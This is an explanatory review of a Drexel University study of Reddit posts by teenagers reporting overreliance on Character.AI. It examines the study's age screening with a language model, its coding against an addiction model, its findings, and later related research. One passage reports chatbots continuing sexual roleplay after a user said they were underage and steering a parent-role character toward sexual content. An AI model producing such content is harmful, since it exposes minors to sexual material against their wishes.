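# The Drexel study of teen overreliance on AI companion chatbots

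## How the study found and coded 318 posts by teenagers

AI companion chatbots are built for continuing social or emotional conversation, often in the role of a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In April 2026, a team led from Drexel University in Philadelphia published *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026), a study of teenagers who felt they had come to depend on one such service, Character.AI. The team analysed 318 posts from the discussion site Reddit. Many of the writers had started out looking for comfort or creative play and then formed an attachment they struggled to break. Some reported lost sleep, worse schoolwork and strained relationships. Across the posts as a whole, the team found all six signs in a widely used model of behavioral addiction, which means a harmful loss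 of control over an activity that involves no drug, such as gaming.

The first author, Mohammad Namvarpour, is a doctoral student. The lab of Afsaneh Razi, an assistant professor, led the research, according to *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, Drexel University's press release for the paper. *Romance, Relief, and Regret* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025), a preprint released in July 2025 ahead of formal publication, had already reported on 318 posts. The version for CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, has a plainer title and presents the design advice as a set of principles called the CARE framework.

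The researchers use "overreliance" to mean use that a person struggles to control and that disrupts daily life. They avoid "addiction" because of the stigma it carries, but in the preprint they introduce overreliance as their name for digital addiction, so the two terms are closer in meaning than they seem. They studied the posts to learn why teenagers say they began using Character.AI, how closely what they describe matches the known signs of behavioral addiction, and how they describe cutting down or stopping.

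### Character.AI and its forum

Character.AI is a website and app where people chat with AI characters, most of them made by other users. To make one, a user only has to write a name, a description and a greeting, which serve as instructions for the language model that generates the character's replies. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) reports more than 10 million characters and over 20 million monthly users. The characters include imitations of public figures, therapists, trip planners and a piece of cheese. Users can keep up any number of conversations with any number of characters, whereas Replika, an older companion app, gives each user a single companion.

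When the Drexel team collected its posts, anyone aged 13 or over could use Character.AI (16 or over in Europe). In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused the company of endangering children, it announced that it would end "open-ended" chats for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The posts therefore describe a product that teenagers can no longer officially use in the same form.

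r/CharacterAI is the Reddit forum for users of this service and has over 2.5 million members, according to the study. People go there to complain about updates, share conversations and, in the posts relevant here, ask strangers for help. A follow-up, *You Need to Drop the App* (Namvarpour, Mhetras and colleagues, 2026), examined 973 comment threads under 144 posts in which teenagers discussed their overreliance. Most replies offered advice or comfort, though some mocked the writer. Teenagers who post there are writing for an audience and usually want something from it, which probably affects what they include and leave out.

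### Two ideas from psychology

The Drexel study describes the bond between teenager and chatbot as a parasocial relationship, an emotional attachment to a media figure or character who cannot return it. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to describe how audiences relate to performers. For example, a viewer may feel that she knows a television host well, though the host doesn't know she exists.

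Researchers disagree about whether the term fits chatbots. Unlike a television host, a chatbot answers the user, and it can store what the user told it last week and use it in a reply. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a larger study from September 2026, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi acknowledge that some researchers find the term too narrow for this reason, while others keep it because the system has no independent human experience behind its replies.

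The second idea does more work in the study. The psychologist Mark Griffiths set it out in a paper that the authors take as their framework, Griffiths (2005), in *A 'components' model of addiction within a biopsychosocial framework*. Griffiths argues that addictions of every kind, with or without a drug, share six components. A boy who plays an online game (an invented case) can illustrate them all:

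- Salience: the activity becomes the most important thing in his life, and he plans tonight's game all through his lessons.
- Mood modification: he plays to calm down after a row with his parents.
- Tolerance: an hour used to be enough, and now it takes three to get the same feeling.
- Withdrawal: a weekend without internet leaves him anxious and irritable.
- Conflict: the game damages his friendships and his grades, or he wants to stop and plays on anyway.
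- Relapse: he deletes the game, then reinstalls it two weeks later and is soon back to his old hours.

Griffiths (2019) holds that nobody should class a behavior as an addiction unless evidence confirms all six components. The chatbot study also defines the components slightly differently. For Griffiths, salience means being so totally preoccupied with an activity that a person constantly thinks about the next time when not doing it. Drexel University describes it as a deepening emotional attachment to the bots in place of people. The two often go together, but a teenager could be emotionally attached to a character without thinking about it all day.

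### From 6,133 posts to 318

Namvarpour and colleagues searched r/CharacterAI for posts written between 1 January 2023 and 8 April 2025. They began with the search terms addict\*, dependant, dependent, obsess\*, attach\* and rely\*. The asterisk stands for any ending, so addict\* finds "addicted", "addiction" and "addictive", while rely\* finds "relying" but misses "relied" and "reliance". After reading some of the results, they added words that came up repeatedly, including "quit", "craving", "unhealthy", "escaping" and "social life", and the phrase "I can't live without". They kept addict\* despite their reservations about the word, because teenagers use it about themselves. A teenager who enjoys the app and never uses these words would not appear in the results.

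The search returned 6,133 posts. The researchers then removed duplicates and posts whose text was gone, but the published figures for this step do not add up. The researchers report removing 746 posts, including 428 duplicates and 170 marked "removed" or "deleted". Those two groups total 598, and subtracting 598 from 6,133 gives 5,535, the total used in the next step. Removing 746 would have left 5,387. Either the 746 is a mistake or the difference of 148 posts has some other explanation. The discrepancy would matter to anyone trying to repeat the study, but it can hardly affect the findings, because the next step discarded about 91 percent of the remaining posts, and at that rate only about 13 of the 148 would have been kept.

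The researchers then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to classify whether each of the 5,535 posts came from someone aged 13 to 17, which left 497. While reading these closely for the analysis, they discarded 179, more than a third, leaving 318. In the preprint they call the discarded posts "irrelevant" without saying how many were off topic and how many were from people outside the age range. The study's percentages are shares of posts, not of teenagers, since one person may have written several.

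### How well the age check worked

Reddit does not show users' ages, so the researchers had to rely on what users revealed. They told GPT-4o mini to be strict and to work in three steps. First, it had to pick out clues, such as "I'm sixteen", "I'm a minor" or a reference to school, while ignoring slang and a dramatic tone. Then it had to score each clue from 1 to 5 for how strongly it pointed to a teenager, and keep only the 4s and 5s. Finally, it had to answer "yes" if several strong clues agreed, or if the post "explicitly states their age or suggests they are a teen".

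The instructions allowed an implied age as well as a stated one. The abstract of the CHI paper describes the writers as users who "self-disclosed as 13-17 years old", which a reader would naturally take to mean that each of them gave an age. But an 18-year-old who mentioned a high school and strict parents might well pass. Even "I'm a minor", which the researchers gave the model as an example of a "yes", could come from a 12-year-old.

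References to school count as evidence of age, so a post about failing grades is more likely to be included than one about a lonely summer. Some of the academic trouble in the final sample may be there because it helped the model identify the poster as a teenager.

To test the model, the first author labelled 100 randomly chosen posts by hand and compared the two sets of answers. The result was a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level:

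kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance matters when one answer is rare. GPT-4o mini passed about 9 posts in every 100, so a rater who answered "no" every time, without considering anyone's age, would agree with it on about 91 but have a kappa of zero.

The same rarity means that a handful of posts can decide whether the age check looks excellent or middling. The preprint does not give the counts behind the 0.74, so the counts in this example are invented. Suppose that the author and the model both mark 7 posts "yes" and 89 posts "no", and that each marks 2 posts "yes" that the other marks "no". They agree on 96 posts out of 100. Each marks 9 posts "yes", so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.836. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or 0.76, close to the published figure. It would fall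 to 0.63 with one more disagreement in each direction (6 joint "yes" answers and 88 joint "no" answers), and rise to 0.88 with one fewer.

Kappa also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but including an adult is worse for this study than missing a teenager. Missing a teenager only makes the sample smaller, while including an adult puts that person's post in the findings as a teenager's. In the invented example, the author judges 2 of the model's 9 "yes" answers to be wrong. If that rate held for all 497 posts, about 110 would come from people outside the age range. The researchers may have caught many of these when they read the posts themselves and discarded 179.

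Better evidence on this point came later, from the September 2026 study, in which Namvarpour and colleagues used the same model for a similar task. They tested it on 1,000 posts and reported a kappa of 0.771. Of the posts the model labelled as teenage, 95.4 percent were by teenagers, and it found 74 percent of all the teenage posts. The screen therefore missed many teenagers but let in few adults, which is better than the reverse. These results support the earlier study only indirectly, because the instructions and forums were different. The test posts also do not look typical of the later study's own material. The published scores imply that the model accepted about a quarter of the test posts, but it later accepted 6,511 of 9,884 candidate posts, or two-thirds.

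The first study probably missed many posts by teenagers too. Blake and colleagues studied Character.AI's official community on Discord, a chat platform, and found that half of its most engaged users were aged 13 to 17. If r/CharacterAI has a similar mix, a screen that keeps 9% of posts leaves out most of what teenagers wrote there, because most people do not mention their age or their homework when they complain about an app.

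This kind of test cannot establish how old the writers were. The human rater read the same text as the model and had no birth dates to check it against, so kappa shows only that the two drew similar conclusions from similar clues. In the later study, the authors are more careful, stating that the classifier did not verify anyone's age and calling the posts "teen relevant", a description that would also suit the 318 posts.

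### Coding the posts

The researchers used thematic analysis, which involves reading texts closely, labelling passages and grouping the labels into broader themes. The labels are called codes, and a codebook defines each one. The code "Feels shame", for example, covers posts in which a teenager mentions embarrassment or guilt about how much they use a chatbot, and often mentions hiding it.

For the questions about starting and stopping, the team wrote codes as they read the posts, without a fixed list, and then sorted the codes into themes. For example, "loneliness or social isolation" became part of a wider theme of emotional and psychological support. For the question about addiction, they started with Griffiths's six components as themes. The codes still came from the posts, but each one had to go under one of the six components.

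This choice limited how posts could be coded. A post by someone upset that an update had removed a favourite character was coded as withdrawal. That is defensible, but another reader might have called it grief or an ordinary complaint about a product, and neither was available as a heading. The researchers explain that they all come from computer science and human-computer interaction and have no formal training in psychology, so they preferred to apply an established model as it stood rather than adapt one outside their expertise. They also list the mapping among the study's limitations because it may have oversimplified the emotions involved.

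The researchers met several times to merge overlapping codes, sharpen definitions and settle disagreements. The first author alone then applied the final codebook to all 318 posts. They report no agreement score for this stage, and the study's only kappa is for the writers' ages, not the themes. Qualitative researchers disagree about whether such scores are worth having, and some consider a single careful coder acceptable. But the paper also gives a count and a percentage for every code, and agreement matters more for counts. Many of the codes cover fewer than 20 posts, so a second coder who was a little stricter about what counts as shame or relapse could change those numbers noticeably.

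The university's ethics board decided that the project was not human-subjects research because the posts were public and the researchers had no contact with the posters. The researchers still removed identifying details and paraphrased the excerpts they published, because anyone can find a Reddit account by pasting an exact sentence from a post into a search engine, and the posters were apparently minors writing about loneliness, family trouble and mental illness. The quotations in the paper are therefore the researchers' rewordings, which can show what a teenager reported but are poor evidence of the teenager's exact words.

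## What the teenagers said about starting, harm and quitting

In most of the 318 posts, the writer does not explain why they started using Character.AI. Namvarpour and colleagues coded five reasons: coping with stress or distress (39 posts), loneliness (24), support with mental health (13), a creative outlet (10) and entertainment (8). These add up to 94, so at least 224 posts, or 70 percent, received none of the five codes. Drexel University reports that about a quarter of all 318 posts involved emotional or psychological support and just over 5 percent involved creative use or entertainment. Among the posts with a coded reason, support came up about four times as often as creative use or entertainment.

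That ratio probably overstates how many teenagers come to the app for comfort. The search terms picked out people who were worried about their use, and someone who made up a few pirate stories and got bored would have had no reason to post about it. The codes also mix teenagers' reasons for starting with reasons that came later. The coping code covers teenagers who use Character.AI as a primary way to manage stress. One of them wrote that the site had become their main way of coping, which doesn't tell us why they first tried it. Another used it occasionally until they began to sink into depression, then every day.

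### Comfort, company and stories

Many of the teenagers valued having somewhere to talk without being judged. One used the app to discuss things they could never tell anyone in real life. Another needed to talk but lacked the courage to open up to the people around them. The most serious account came from a teenager who had dropped out of school at 15, had seen "countless therapists" and could see no reason to keep going. They wrote that everything changed after they found Character.AI. Nobody can check this account or the reports of harm, so they deserve equal weight.

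Users choose who the character is, and several teenagers chose one to fill a gap in their lives. One made a bot as a father figure and took comfort in having a good father. Another, whose parents often seemed to dislike them, felt more stable and better supported after talking to parental characters. Others had chatbots play a girlfriend, a best friend or a favourite celebrity. In the September 2026 study, Namvarpour and colleagues cite a user whose chatbot was therapist, friend, partner and listener at once and never asked for anything in return.

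Some teenagers were uneasy about these roles. One asked on Reddit whether it was healthy to rely on bots for the parental guidance they lacked. Another had turned to romantic, parental and best-friend characters for contact they were too nervous to ask for in real life, but felt even more isolated because it was only AI.

Some teenagers described happier, creative uses. One liked making stories with their own characters without writing everything alone. Another drew fan art and was working on a comic that followed the plot of their chats. A third enjoyed roleplaying on their own terms, about whatever subject they were fixated on at the time. The enjoyment could also make it hard to stop, because a story with an AI character can go on indefinitely.

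The September 2026 study reports benefits that the first study has no codes for. One user practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the confidence to tell their crush. Another tried out different pronouns with a chatbot, which felt less awkward than with a person, and realised that their assigned gender did not fit them. A third found it easier to describe their panic through a roleplay scene than to explain it to someone directly. The first two used the chatbot to work out something about their lives away from it, whereas the father and girlfriend characters mostly stood in for people who were missing.

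The later study is much larger, with 3,930 posts, but it is not fully independent of the first. More than half of its posts (2,254) come from r/CharacterAI, the forum the team had already searched, so the two studies may share some posts. Both probably undercount benefits, the first because of its search terms and the second because Namvarpour and colleagues told the language model that selected quotations to prioritise dependence, distress and other harms.

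### How use grew into attachment

The researchers compared the posts with behavioral addiction by sorting 18 codes under Griffiths's six components. The table lists the components in roughly the order a user might experience them. A post could have several codes, so the counts below add up to 394, more than the number of posts.

| Component | Codes and number of posts |
|---|---|
| Mood modification | Improves mood (13) |
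| Tolerance | Started out innocent (13); increase in use (5) |
| Salience | Attached to bots (43); obsessive use (30); replacing emotional attachment (25); losing relationships and growing more isolated (24); chatbot as companion or real person (22) |
| Conflict | Frustrated about own use (60); puts Character.AI before everything else (40); concerned about own use (27); feels shame (18); gives up hobbies (16); other people concerned (10) |
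| Withdrawal | Upset by updates (22); trying similar sites (6); thinking about Character.AI after quitting (5) |
| Relapse | Describes a relapse (15) |

Mood modification here means turning to the bots to feel better. One teenager, who called their own use unhealthy, mostly used bots to be comforted and told that the bots believed in them. Only 13 posts have this code, but the experience was surely more common, since the coping code from the question about starting has almost the same definition and covers 39 posts.

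There is little evidence of tolerance, or needing more and more use. Five posts mention increasing use, and 13 describe a casual or joking start that became serious. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a single week, nearly 13 hours a day, and asked how that had happened. The published wording doesn't make clear whether this was for the whole phone or one app. Another teenager remembered spending over ten hours a day on Character.AI. The researchers also write that posts often mentioned more than 15 hours on the platform, but they don't say whether this was per day, per week or over some other period.

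Most of the salience codes concern attachment to the bots. One teenager had considered a character their girlfriend for months and thought about her all day. Another wrote that a character had treated them more kindly than anyone they had known, and that her virtual hugs brought them joy. They were heartbroken when she stopped showing care, though they understood that she wasn't real.

Several other users knew their chatbot was not real and were attached to it anyway. One of them, in the September 2026 study, felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. These users would learn nothing new from a reminder that they are talking to a machine.

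Some posts described both attachment to a bot and trouble with people, but it is hard to tell which came first. Teenagers gave loneliness as a reason for using Character.AI in 24 posts, and described lost or neglected relationships as a result of using it in 24 (not necessarily the same ones). One teenager started after a girlfriend broke up with them. Another used the app so much that they stopped answering the friend who had introduced them to it, which they still regretted. A third felt empty when they tried to quit and had come to prefer talking to bots. For some teenagers, each problem could easily make the other worse, with loneliness leading them to the app and long hours there leaving even less time for friends.

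### What it cost them

The most common code in the study is frustration with one's own use, which appears in 60 posts, or nearly one in five. It falls under conflict, which here means wanting to keep using the chatbot while feeling bad about it. One teenager hated how much the app had affected them and wanted to quit or at least take a break, but felt they would "go crazy without it". A 14-year-old complained that the app kept them online for hours, distorted their self-image and made them feel awful.

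Some of the posts under conflict are much milder. In the 27 posts coded as concern, people asked whether their use was normal, which someone can ask without having been harmed. One teenager knew they spent a lot of time on the app and wondered whether that was really bad if it brought them joy. Shame appeared in 18 posts and had partly to do with other people. One writer never talked about how much they used the app because they expected others to judge them.

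The researchers coded 40 posts as describing teenagers who put Character.AI ahead of everything else, including responsibilities, friends and self-care. One teenager used it at home and through every break and lunch at school, and had skipped classes to use it. Another lay in bed with their phone, missed meals and let their sleep schedule slip. In 16 posts, teenagers said they had given up hobbies. One stopped drawing and no longer read or wrote fan fiction, because everything they used to put on paper was going to "a soulless bot". Another teenager, however, had started drawing because of Character.AI.

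The researchers and Drexel University highlight lost sleep and falling grades among the harms, but the study has no separate code for either. Posts about them are scattered among other codes, such as obsessive use and putting the app first, so readers can't tell from the study how many posts mentioned each problem. Some teenagers stayed up late chatting, while one was too frightened to sleep in case an update removed the character they called their lover. A former straight-A student wrote that they had lost the motivation to do anything. The chatbot could have caused this, but so could depression, which might also have led to the chatbot use.

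In their September 2026 study, Namvarpour and colleagues identified sleep and academic effects as topics but gave no separate count for either. Their largest theme, with 1,730 posts, covers moral, social and academic problems. It also includes posts about using AI to write schoolwork or get around AI detectors, so not all 1,730 are reports of harm from companions.

One user in that study kept choosing the chatbot over revision as exams approached. Another did well in several hard classes but didn't feel happy about it, because they were still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. That user's grades alone would not have shown a problem.

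Almost all the codes in the first study concern how much teenagers used Character.AI or how strongly they felt about it, and none covers harm from what the characters wrote. In the later study, one user told a bot during a roleplay that they were underage, and it carried on with sexual language and unwanted physical contact with the user's character. Another user set up a character as a parent, and the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. A teenager could have an experience like this in the first ten minutes of use, without being dependent on the chatbot. The theme of characters drifting into unwanted romantic or sexual behaviour has 801 posts, though many may be ordinary complaints about a bot's personality.

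### Trying to stop

Withdrawal in this study means feeling sad, anxious or incomplete when not talking to the bots. One teenager deleted the app but still thought about their characters every day and felt they had abandoned them. The study coded only five posts for thoughts like these after quitting. The most common withdrawal code, with 22 posts, was distress about updates. In these cases the company had changed the product, and the teenager had not necessarily tried to quit. After the site deleted several of one writer's favourite characters, the writer said it still hurt, even though they knew their dependence had been very unhealthy. Another, who had built up a whole life story with a favourite bot, asked whether it was healthy to cry because he was down.

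A temporary loss of access could be just as upsetting. In the September 2026 study, one user had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. A teenager in the first study felt anxious whenever they were away from their bot, but once they were chatting, they felt bad because the characters were fake.

Fifteen posts describe a relapse. One teenager had deleted the app countless times and always reinstalled it when feeling low. A 15-year-old who felt they should be out living their life kept reinstalling it shortly after each attempt to quit. A third described a cycle of addiction, attempts to move on, meltdowns, feelings of vulnerability and relapse.

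Many of the teenagers used the app for comfort, which may explain why they relapsed. When they quit, they had to get through the sadness of quitting without the thing they normally used when they were sad. Reinstalling the app takes a few seconds, while finding another source of comfort may take months. The posts can't establish that this causes the relapses, but it is consistent with the account of the teenager who came back whenever they felt low.

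### Who actually stopped

The researchers used four codes for cutting down or stopping: realising the harm (40 posts), asking Reddit how to quit (36), new social interactions (18) and annoyance at filters (17). A teenager who realises the app is harming them may want to stop but still use it every day. Most of those asking for advice had presumably not managed to stop, although one who asked how to avoid a relapse probably had. By definition, only the last two codes are limited to people who were using Character.AI less or had left. Together they cover at most 35 posts, or 11 percent of the total.

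Some of the 40 who recognised the harm had also quit, though the study doesn't report how many. One had stopped about a week earlier, after realising that they had spent the whole summer talking to AI and were no closer to a real romantic relationship. Another said they were leaving the app for good. However, one teenager expressed only a wish to have memories of being 17 that weren't all of chatbots and Reddit.

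Namvarpour and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that teenagers' overreliance "often ended" when they reflected on the harm. That goes further than the results, where the researchers describe this realisation as the most common reason for *wanting* to cut down. They also did not follow anyone over time. Some teenagers who relapsed did so within days or weeks, so a person who quit a week ago may well be using the app again.

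The most encouraging accounts are from teenagers who left chatbots for other people. One lost the urge to use Character.AI after spending more time with friends. Another got a boyfriend and saw no reason to keep roleplaying with a bot when they had "the real thing". Going back to school or starting a job had a similar effect on some, often without any decision to quit. These accounts may mean that teenagers need more company and fewer chatbots. However, someone whose mood is already improving is also more likely to go out and make friends, and the 18 posts don't show which explanation is right.

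Evidence from other users also suggests that trying to break the habit is often not enough. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), a study of Reddit users of all ages, users rated this approach as helpful in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15. Many of the things they did find helpful were creative activities without the chatbot, such as writing stories, drawing or roleplaying with other people.

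Most of the 17 teenagers who left over filters did so because they thought Character.AI had got worse, not because they had decided they were using it too much. One quit when the filters started blocking even hugs. The teenager who had once spent over ten hours a day on the app found that it "lost its spark" after the developers banned violent content. A parent might be wrong to see this kind of quitting as a success, because a teenager who leaves bored with the characters may look for better ones elsewhere. Six posts in the study describe trying similar sites after being disappointed with this one.

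## Whether the posts show addiction, and how far they generalise

Namvarpour told Drexel University that the conflict, withdrawal and relapse described in the posts suggest "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use". This reasoning makes sense, because teenagers who love gaming and play for hours a day don't usually want to give it up, feel anxious without it, or delete a game and reinstall it a week later. The strength of the argument depends on how many posts show these signs and on what the researchers counted as examples.

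### What the totals show

Because one post can have several codes, the counts for a component's codes may add up to more than the number of posts that showed it. For conflict, the number of posts is between 60 (the count for its most common code, if all the other conflict codes were on those same posts) and 171 (if no post had two conflict codes). The last column of the table gives this range for each component.

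| Component | Times coded | Share of all coding | Possible number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 171 | 43% | 60 to 171 |
| Salience | 144 | 37% | 43 to 144 |
| Withdrawal | 33 | 8% | 22 to 33 |
| Tolerance | 18 | 5% | 13 to 18 |
| Relapse | 15 | 4% | 15 |
| Mood modification | 13 | 3% | 13 |

Conflict and salience make up four-fifths of the coding, partly because conflict has six codes and salience has five, while relapse and mood modification have one each. The average conflict or salience code covers about 29 posts, compared with 15 for relapse, so the real gap is smaller than the gap in the totals. Still, conflict is the only one of Namvarpour's three signs that is common in the posts.

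The best evidence of conflict is the 60 posts by teenagers frustrated with their own use, because many of them wanted to stop and felt unable to. The other conflict codes are weaker evidence. They include milder posts asking whether heavy use is normal and 10 posts mentioning that family or friends were worried, which is weaker because parents also worry about harmless hobbies.

The withdrawal total is even weaker evidence of addiction, because 22 of its 33 codes are for distress at changes the company made and only 5 are for thinking about the bots after quitting.

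Salience is a doubtful sign of harm. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* draws the conclusion in its title from an analysis of two questionnaires. If the same is true of chatbots, the second-largest total in the table is weak evidence that these teenagers had a problem. The largest salience code in the Drexel study covers strong emotional bonds with characters, whether or not the bonds did any damage. A defender of the model could blame the questionnaires for asking how much people think about an activity without asking whether it harms them, but this code has the same fault.

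### All six signs, but in different people

The researchers found all six signs across the posts, but Griffiths's test is for individuals and requires one person to show all six. In *Is "Loss of Control" Always a Consequence of Addiction?*, for example, Griffiths describes salience as the activity becoming the most important one in "the person's life". If one teenager relapses, another chats to cheer up and a third uses the app more and more, the group shows three signs but each teenager shows only one.

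At most 13 of the 318 posts, or 4 percent, could show all six signs, because only 13 have the code for mood modification. Also counting the 39 posts about coping as mood modification would raise that limit only to 15, because only 15 posts describe a relapse. Namvarpour and colleagues don't report whether any post combined all six.

The posts contain too little detail to diagnose any of the teenagers with addiction or to rule it out. A clinician would ask about each symptom, but someone writing a few sentences to ask how to quit has no reason to list them all.

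### Who is missing from the posts

The two largest totals in the table partly reflect the words the researchers searched for. Posts containing "quit" will often be about wanting to stop, which counts as conflict, and searching for attach\* finds posts about attachment, which counts as salience.

The search also weakens one of the study's main conclusions. The researchers write that teenagers who became overreliant were more likely to give emotional reasons for starting than creative or fun ones, and argue from this that chatbots are more than entertainment. Their data can't show that emotional motives lead to overreliance, because they have no comparison group. If 80 percent of all teenage users started for comfort (an invented figure), finding the same share among overreliant teenagers would not show that starting for comfort raises the risk.

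The nearest thing to a comparison group is in *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,489 posts from two general forums for teenagers and 139 from six parenting forums. The researchers searched for product names and general words such as "chatbot", but not for terms related to dependence, and had a language model code the posts. About 31 percent of the teen posts discussed using AI for emotional support or personal advice, and 16 percent discussed roleplay or other imaginative uses, a ratio of about two to one. In the Drexel study, the ratio of emotional to creative or entertainment codes is about four to one.

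Comfort is therefore a common topic even when researchers aren't looking for dependence, which probably explains part of the Drexel result. The rest of the gap might mean that emotional use is riskier, or it might come from differences in definition, because Berkane and colleagues included everyday advice from general assistants such as ChatGPT and coded what people used AI for, not why they started.

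The teenagers in that study mentioned benefits more often than risks (40 percent of posts against 31 percent), so their posts were much less bleak than the Drexel ones. But the risk they raised most often was attachment and dependence, which came up in 19 percent of posts. This is good evidence that the worry exists outside forums for Character.AI users. These percentages are shares of posts about AI companions, and a person can raise a risk without suffering from it, so the result doesn't mean that 19 percent of teenagers are dependent.

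Only 5 percent of parents' posts mentioned emotional support as a benefit, compared with 27 percent of teenagers' posts, while 47 percent of parents' posts raised sexual or age-inappropriate content, compared with 6 percent of teenagers' posts. The researchers attribute the difference to parents noticing what leaves visible signs. A sexual message stands out in a chat log, and a parent may catch a child chatting at 2 a.m., but a conversation about a fight with a friend looks ordinary.

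That is plausible, though parents also tend to post after discovering something alarming, and some of their children were much younger than the teenagers in the other forums. The 5 percent represents only seven posts, and the language model agreed only moderately with human coders about this benefit (a kappa of 0.57). These problems probably don't explain all of such a wide gap, and if they don't, asking parents would be a poor way to find out how many teenagers turn to chatbots for support.

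Namvarpour and colleagues accept that their sample may overrepresent people who recognised a problem and chose to write about it. They argue that Reddit users post anonymously and when they feel like it, so they have less reason to make themselves look good, and are less likely to misremember, than people in a survey or interview. That is a good reason to take the posts seriously, but the sample still leaves out teenagers who never post.

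The researchers also say that they wanted depth and kept enough posts that more would add no new ideas. For that purpose, 318 posts may well be enough. They came from 291 accounts, 268 of which contributed a single post, so a few prolific users didn't produce the findings. But the researchers describe their aim as a "representative sample for qualitative analysis", and the sample seems to represent only English-language posts that their search could find in one forum.

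### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Some researchers object to the label "addiction". In 2025, Víctor Ciudad-Fernández, Cora von Hammerstein and Joël Billieux published a critique called *People are not becoming "AIholic"*. According to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, critics reviewed earlier work and found too little evidence that people suffer negative consequences or functional impairment, meaning they can no longer manage ordinary life.

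Namvarpour and colleagues mention a related objection in their paper, that existing scales borrow from models of substance abuse. This can mislead, because needing more of a drug to get the same effect is a warning sign, but a teenager who chats more this month than last may just be on holiday or in the middle of a good story.

The *AI Genie* researchers offer their results partly as an answer to the critics. They analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 forums, all by people who described their own use as addictive. At least one symptom appeared in 197 of them: salience (109), conflict (63), relapse (45), withdrawal (38) and mood modification (28). Conflict matters most here because the researchers defined it as use that interferes with other tasks and impairs normal functioning.

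One user had five of Griffiths's six signs of addiction at once, which seems to go beyond enthusiasm. They went back to the chatbots whenever they tried an old hobby and reinstalled the app each time they deleted it. They felt physical pain in their chest when doing anything else, and only chatting relieved the stress.

The missing sign was tolerance, which the researchers did not observe in its usual form in any entry. They more often saw people widen their use, by opening more conversations or turning to chatbots for more kinds of task and support. They suggest that tolerance may need a broader definition for chatbots. Perhaps it does, but if researchers redefine a sign whenever it fails to appear, they can no longer use the six-part test to rule out addiction.

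The posts partly answer the critics. Some people do report that chatbots are disrupting their lives, and the newness of the concept is no reason to dismiss them. It's less clear how often this happens. Everyone in the sample already thought they were addicted, yet fewer than one in five entries described impairment. That may be an undercount, since people don't list every symptom in a post. The critics could also fairly ask for evidence beyond self-report, such as school records or clinical assessments.

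The same study gives a reason to doubt that "addiction" describes a single problem. The researchers sorted 224 of the entries into three types:

- Escapist Roleplay (125 entries): the user becomes so immersed in fictional worlds that they interfere with real life.
- Pseudosocial Companion (86): the user becomes attached to a chatbot as if it were a real friend, partner or relative.
- Epistemic Rabbit Hole (13): the user compulsively asks question after question, sometimes believing that this is productive.

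Roleplay was the most common type, which seems to conflict with the Drexel team's emphasis on emotional over creative motives. The two findings may be compatible, because people can also use a fantasy world to avoid distress. In 22 entries, users said they were escaping from their lives. But someone who starts writing stories for fun could still develop a serious problem.

The types may also need different help. In 79 entries, people rated something they had tried. Trying to break the habit had mixed results. Roleplay users had much more success replacing the chatbot with hobbies or similar creative activities, which they rated helpful in 18 of 19 entries. Spending more time with people helped all four companion users who rated it, but none of the three roleplay users.

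This pattern makes sense, since spending time with other people may not help someone who misses an unfinished story. But seven people are far too few to confirm it, and those who found a substitute they enjoyed may have been more likely to come back and recommend it.

### The larger study of September 2026

For their September 2026 study, Namvarpour and colleagues searched far more widely, collecting 895,600 posts from 260 forums. They kept the 1.1 percent that scored high enough on a list of keywords, then used a language model to pick out posts that seemed to come from teenagers and copy relevant quotations. They discarded any quotation that didn't match the original post exactly, which left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 authors.

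Next, software grouped quotations with similar meanings, leaving 38 percent of them outside any group. Two of the researchers read through the groups, removed or merged some, and arrived at 53 topics under seven broader themes. They coded together rather than independently, so there is no measure of how much two readers would agree.

The study confirms that attachment, distress and trouble stopping are not limited to Character.AI, since users of Replika, ChatGPT and Janitor AI, another roleplay service, gave similar accounts. It can't confirm how common these problems are, because it shares the first study's main weakness, a search that favoured posts about problems, and in one respect makes it worse. The keywords again included addict\*, quit, craving and attach\*, but also salien\*, conflict\*, withdraw\*, relaps\* and mood\*, which cover the names of five of Griffiths's six components.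 Posts that combined attachment with distress earned extra points, and a happy user's post had little chance of being selected. The researchers say their results are neither a prevalence estimate nor a clinical assessment, and don't establish causation.

The more interesting contribution is an explanation. The researchers no longer organise the posts around signs of addiction. They propose that chatbots become important to people through "perceived reciprocity", the feeling that the chatbot is giving something back. They trace it to three features:

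- Contingent communication: the chatbot responds to what this user has just written.
- Relational continuity: it seems to remember earlier conversations, so that the two appear to have a past together.
- Perceived subjectivity: a stable name, personality and apparent feelings make it seem as though someone is there.

Earlier technologies rarely had all three. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could answer its users but built up no lasting history with them.

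The posts that the first study coded as withdrawal can also be read this way. One user in the later study copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. Another could have recreated a character on a different service, but felt it wouldn't be the same companion. A third said a character was dead to them after an update changed its personality.

These people wanted a particular character back. If they had missed only the activity of chatting, another chatbot should have done nearly as well, so their reaction is more like missing a friend than missing a habit. Both explanations can be true, since people also struggle to leave human relationships that are bad for them.

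Perceived reciprocity is still a hypothesis. The researchers developed it from these posts, so they can't use the same posts to test it. They also don't claim that reciprocity alone causes dependence. They want future studies to follow teenagers of verified age over time and find out whether those who feel it more strongly later become more dependent.

### Use is not dependence

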